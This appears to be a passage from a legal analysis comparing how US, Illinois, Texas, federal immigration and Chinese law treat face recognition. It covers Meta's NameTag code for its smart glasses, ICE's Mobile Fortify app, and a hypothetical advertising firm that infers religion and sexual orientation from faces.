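
On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the app for Meta's smart glasses contained an unreleased face recognition system called NameTag. The system would identify people in view of the camera and alert the wearer, according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Quintin, 2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had examined the app and also found the code. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the system converted faces into biometric signatures and kept unrecognised ones on the phone.

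Meta removed the code the next day but denied that the timing was related to the report. Gizmodo's *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* quotes Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, who complained that WIRED had waited until the fourth paragraph to mention that the feature was switched off. He also said that Meta had made no final decision about it. In April, after more than 70 groups demanded that Meta abandon the plan, a spokesperson had said that competitors sold such a product and Meta did not, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

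Stone's objection matters legally because code that never runs collects no face data, so its presence in the app probably broke neither the Illinois nor the Texas law. If Meta switched the feature on, the wearer could hardly get a written release from everyone on a busy pavement. Meta could argue that the wearer collects the templates, citing a 2022 Illinois appeals court ruling that Apple did not possess face data stored only on its customers' phones. But the Illinois act counts individuals as "private entities", so that argument could leave the wearer liable.

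The defence also wouldn't cover a gallery on Meta's own computers. According to the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma LLP (2026), a class action filed in Chicago on 4 September alleges that Meta used pictures uploaded to Facebook and Instagram to train NameTag and image-generating models, and stored face data taken from those pictures. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that the plaintiffs are two parents and their children. Their claim doesn't depend on whether anyone used the glasses to identify a stranger. But they would have to prove what Meta stored, and after *Zellmer* the result may depend on whether that data can identify anyone.

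Texas had begun investigating Meta's glasses before WIRED found the code. National Law Review ties the investigation to the state's biometric law, and Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* stresses that it was a demand for information and not a lawsuit. The FTC can use a more specific tool, its 2019 settlement with Meta. The settlement requires Meta, as Gizmodo notes, to get "affirmative express consent" from users before scanning their faces, but a passer-by may not be a user.

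In a March letter to Meta, three senators acknowledged that face recognition could help blind people who wear the company's glasses (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). It could also let a wearer outside a clinic or a mosque learn the names of the people going in. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, raised the example of patients when it asked Colorado's attorney general to investigate. Two of the senators wrote to Meta again on 29 October, and Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) quotes them calling the product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 25 November, but their letter can't compel Meta to change anything.

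### Face scans by immigration officers

The state biometric laws offer even less protection against the federal government. Since 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, many of them taken at the border. It can return a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app, later published an internal document stating that people can't refuse the scan and that the government keeps the pictures, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

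No US federal statute specifically authorises face scans of people on the street. The government relies on general immigration powers, which let officers question anyone they believe is a foreigner about their right to be in the country. Under the Fourth Amendment, officers need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, but courts have not settled whether scanning a face in public is a "search" that needs its own justification. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1973 that nobody can expect their face to remain a mystery to the world. Police in the EU, by contrast, must show that each biometric search is strictly necessary.

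Officers can guess a person's ethnicity without software and use that guess to decide whom to scan. In September 2025 the Supreme Court lifted an order that had restricted immigration stops in Los Angeles. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that apparent ethnicity alone can't justify a stop but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others. An officer may therefore consider someone's looks when deciding whether to stop them, and then use the app to find out their nationality.

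Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including the face scans. They said in their complaint that the app had been used more than 100,000 times. They argue that the government has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. They cannot rely on Illinois's own biometric act because it regulates only private entities.

Wrong matches may be easier to challenge than the scans themselves. 404 Media reported that in an Oregon case, the app returned two different names for the same woman. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a false match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated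 conclusion by AI".

By that reasoning, an immigration officer could not arrest someone based on the app alone. But Osorio sued a local detective, and federal officers are much harder to sue for damages. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes a plan to give ICE's face recognition technology to thousands of local police. Suing them might be no easier, because federal law treats local officers deputised for immigration work as federal officers in lawsuits.

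### Consent and its exceptions in China

Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. Its examples include biometric data and religious belief. Sexual orientation isn't named, but it fits the definition, and a 2020 national standard lists it as sensitive. Ethnicity isn't named either, a notable omission given the evidence on Uyghur-detection software.

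A company needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards before it may process sensitive information. If it relies on consent, that consent must be separate from agreement to its general terms. Unlike the GDPR, the law does not recognize legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing. Article 27 allows companies to use information that people have made public, within a reasonable scope, but they need consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights.

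China's more detailed face recognition measures took effect on 1 June 2025. Companies must explain why they need face data, assess the impact beforehand, and normally keep the data on the device that collected them. They may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The measures ban face recognition cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Once a company stores the face data of 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

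The measures define face recognition as identifying individuals, so they might not cover a classifier that labels faces without identifying anyone. They also exempt research and the training of algorithms. A 2023 draft would have banned using face recognition to analyse ethnicity, religion or health, except with separate consent or where necessary for purposes such as national and public security. The final text omits that ban. The general law still applies to such analysis, but a specific rule would have been easier to enforce.

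The general law covers state bodies, but they don't need consent for processing that their statutory duties require. They also don't have to notify people if notice would interfere with those duties. Cameras in public places may identify people where public security requires it, as long as there are signs. State bodies must not exceed what their duties require, but if they do, the body above them orders the correction. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, also helped issue the face recognition measures. A person whom the police have labelled Uyghur or Muslim therefore has little prospect of an independent check.

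### The advertising firm in three places

Suppose the invented firm moves out of the EU and applies the same software to local people's profile pictures without asking them.

| Location | Predicts religion and sexual orientation | Sorts by hair colour only | Adds names by face matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Very probably unlawful | Very probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| US state with no biometric or general privacy law | Probably lawful unless the FTC proves it unfair | Probably lawful | Probably lawful unless the FTC proves it unfair |
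| China | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

Liability in Illinois depends on the use of face templates, whatever traits the firm infers from them. The hair-dye variant therefore carries the same risk as predicting sexual orientation, whereas EU law treats the two very differently. If 20,000 of the people in the pictures live in Illinois, they could together claim $20 million for negligent collection, or $100 million if the firm acted recklessly. The firm might invoke free speech, but an Illinois judge rejected that defence when Clearview AI raised it. Its best way to avoid liability would be to detect headscarves instead of analysing faces, because the Illinois act doesn't regulate headscarf detection, although Article 9 GDPR does.

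In the state without such laws, the decisive difference from EU law is that the firm may do whatever no law forbids, whereas the EU requires a legal basis for all processing of personal data. A landlord who used the "Muslim" list to hide advertisements for flats would still break the federal Fair Housing Act, and the firm would take on strict duties under credit reporting law if it sold labels for deciding who gets a job or a loan.

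Chinese law treats the firm much as the GDPR does, with a maximum fine of 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The firm can't rely on the pictures being public, because exposing someone's religion or sexual orientation has a major effect on their rights. Chinese law differs from EU law when the police want the same labels. They could do the sorting themselves without anyone's consent if they treated it as part of their public security duties, and no court or independent authority would have to approve it first.
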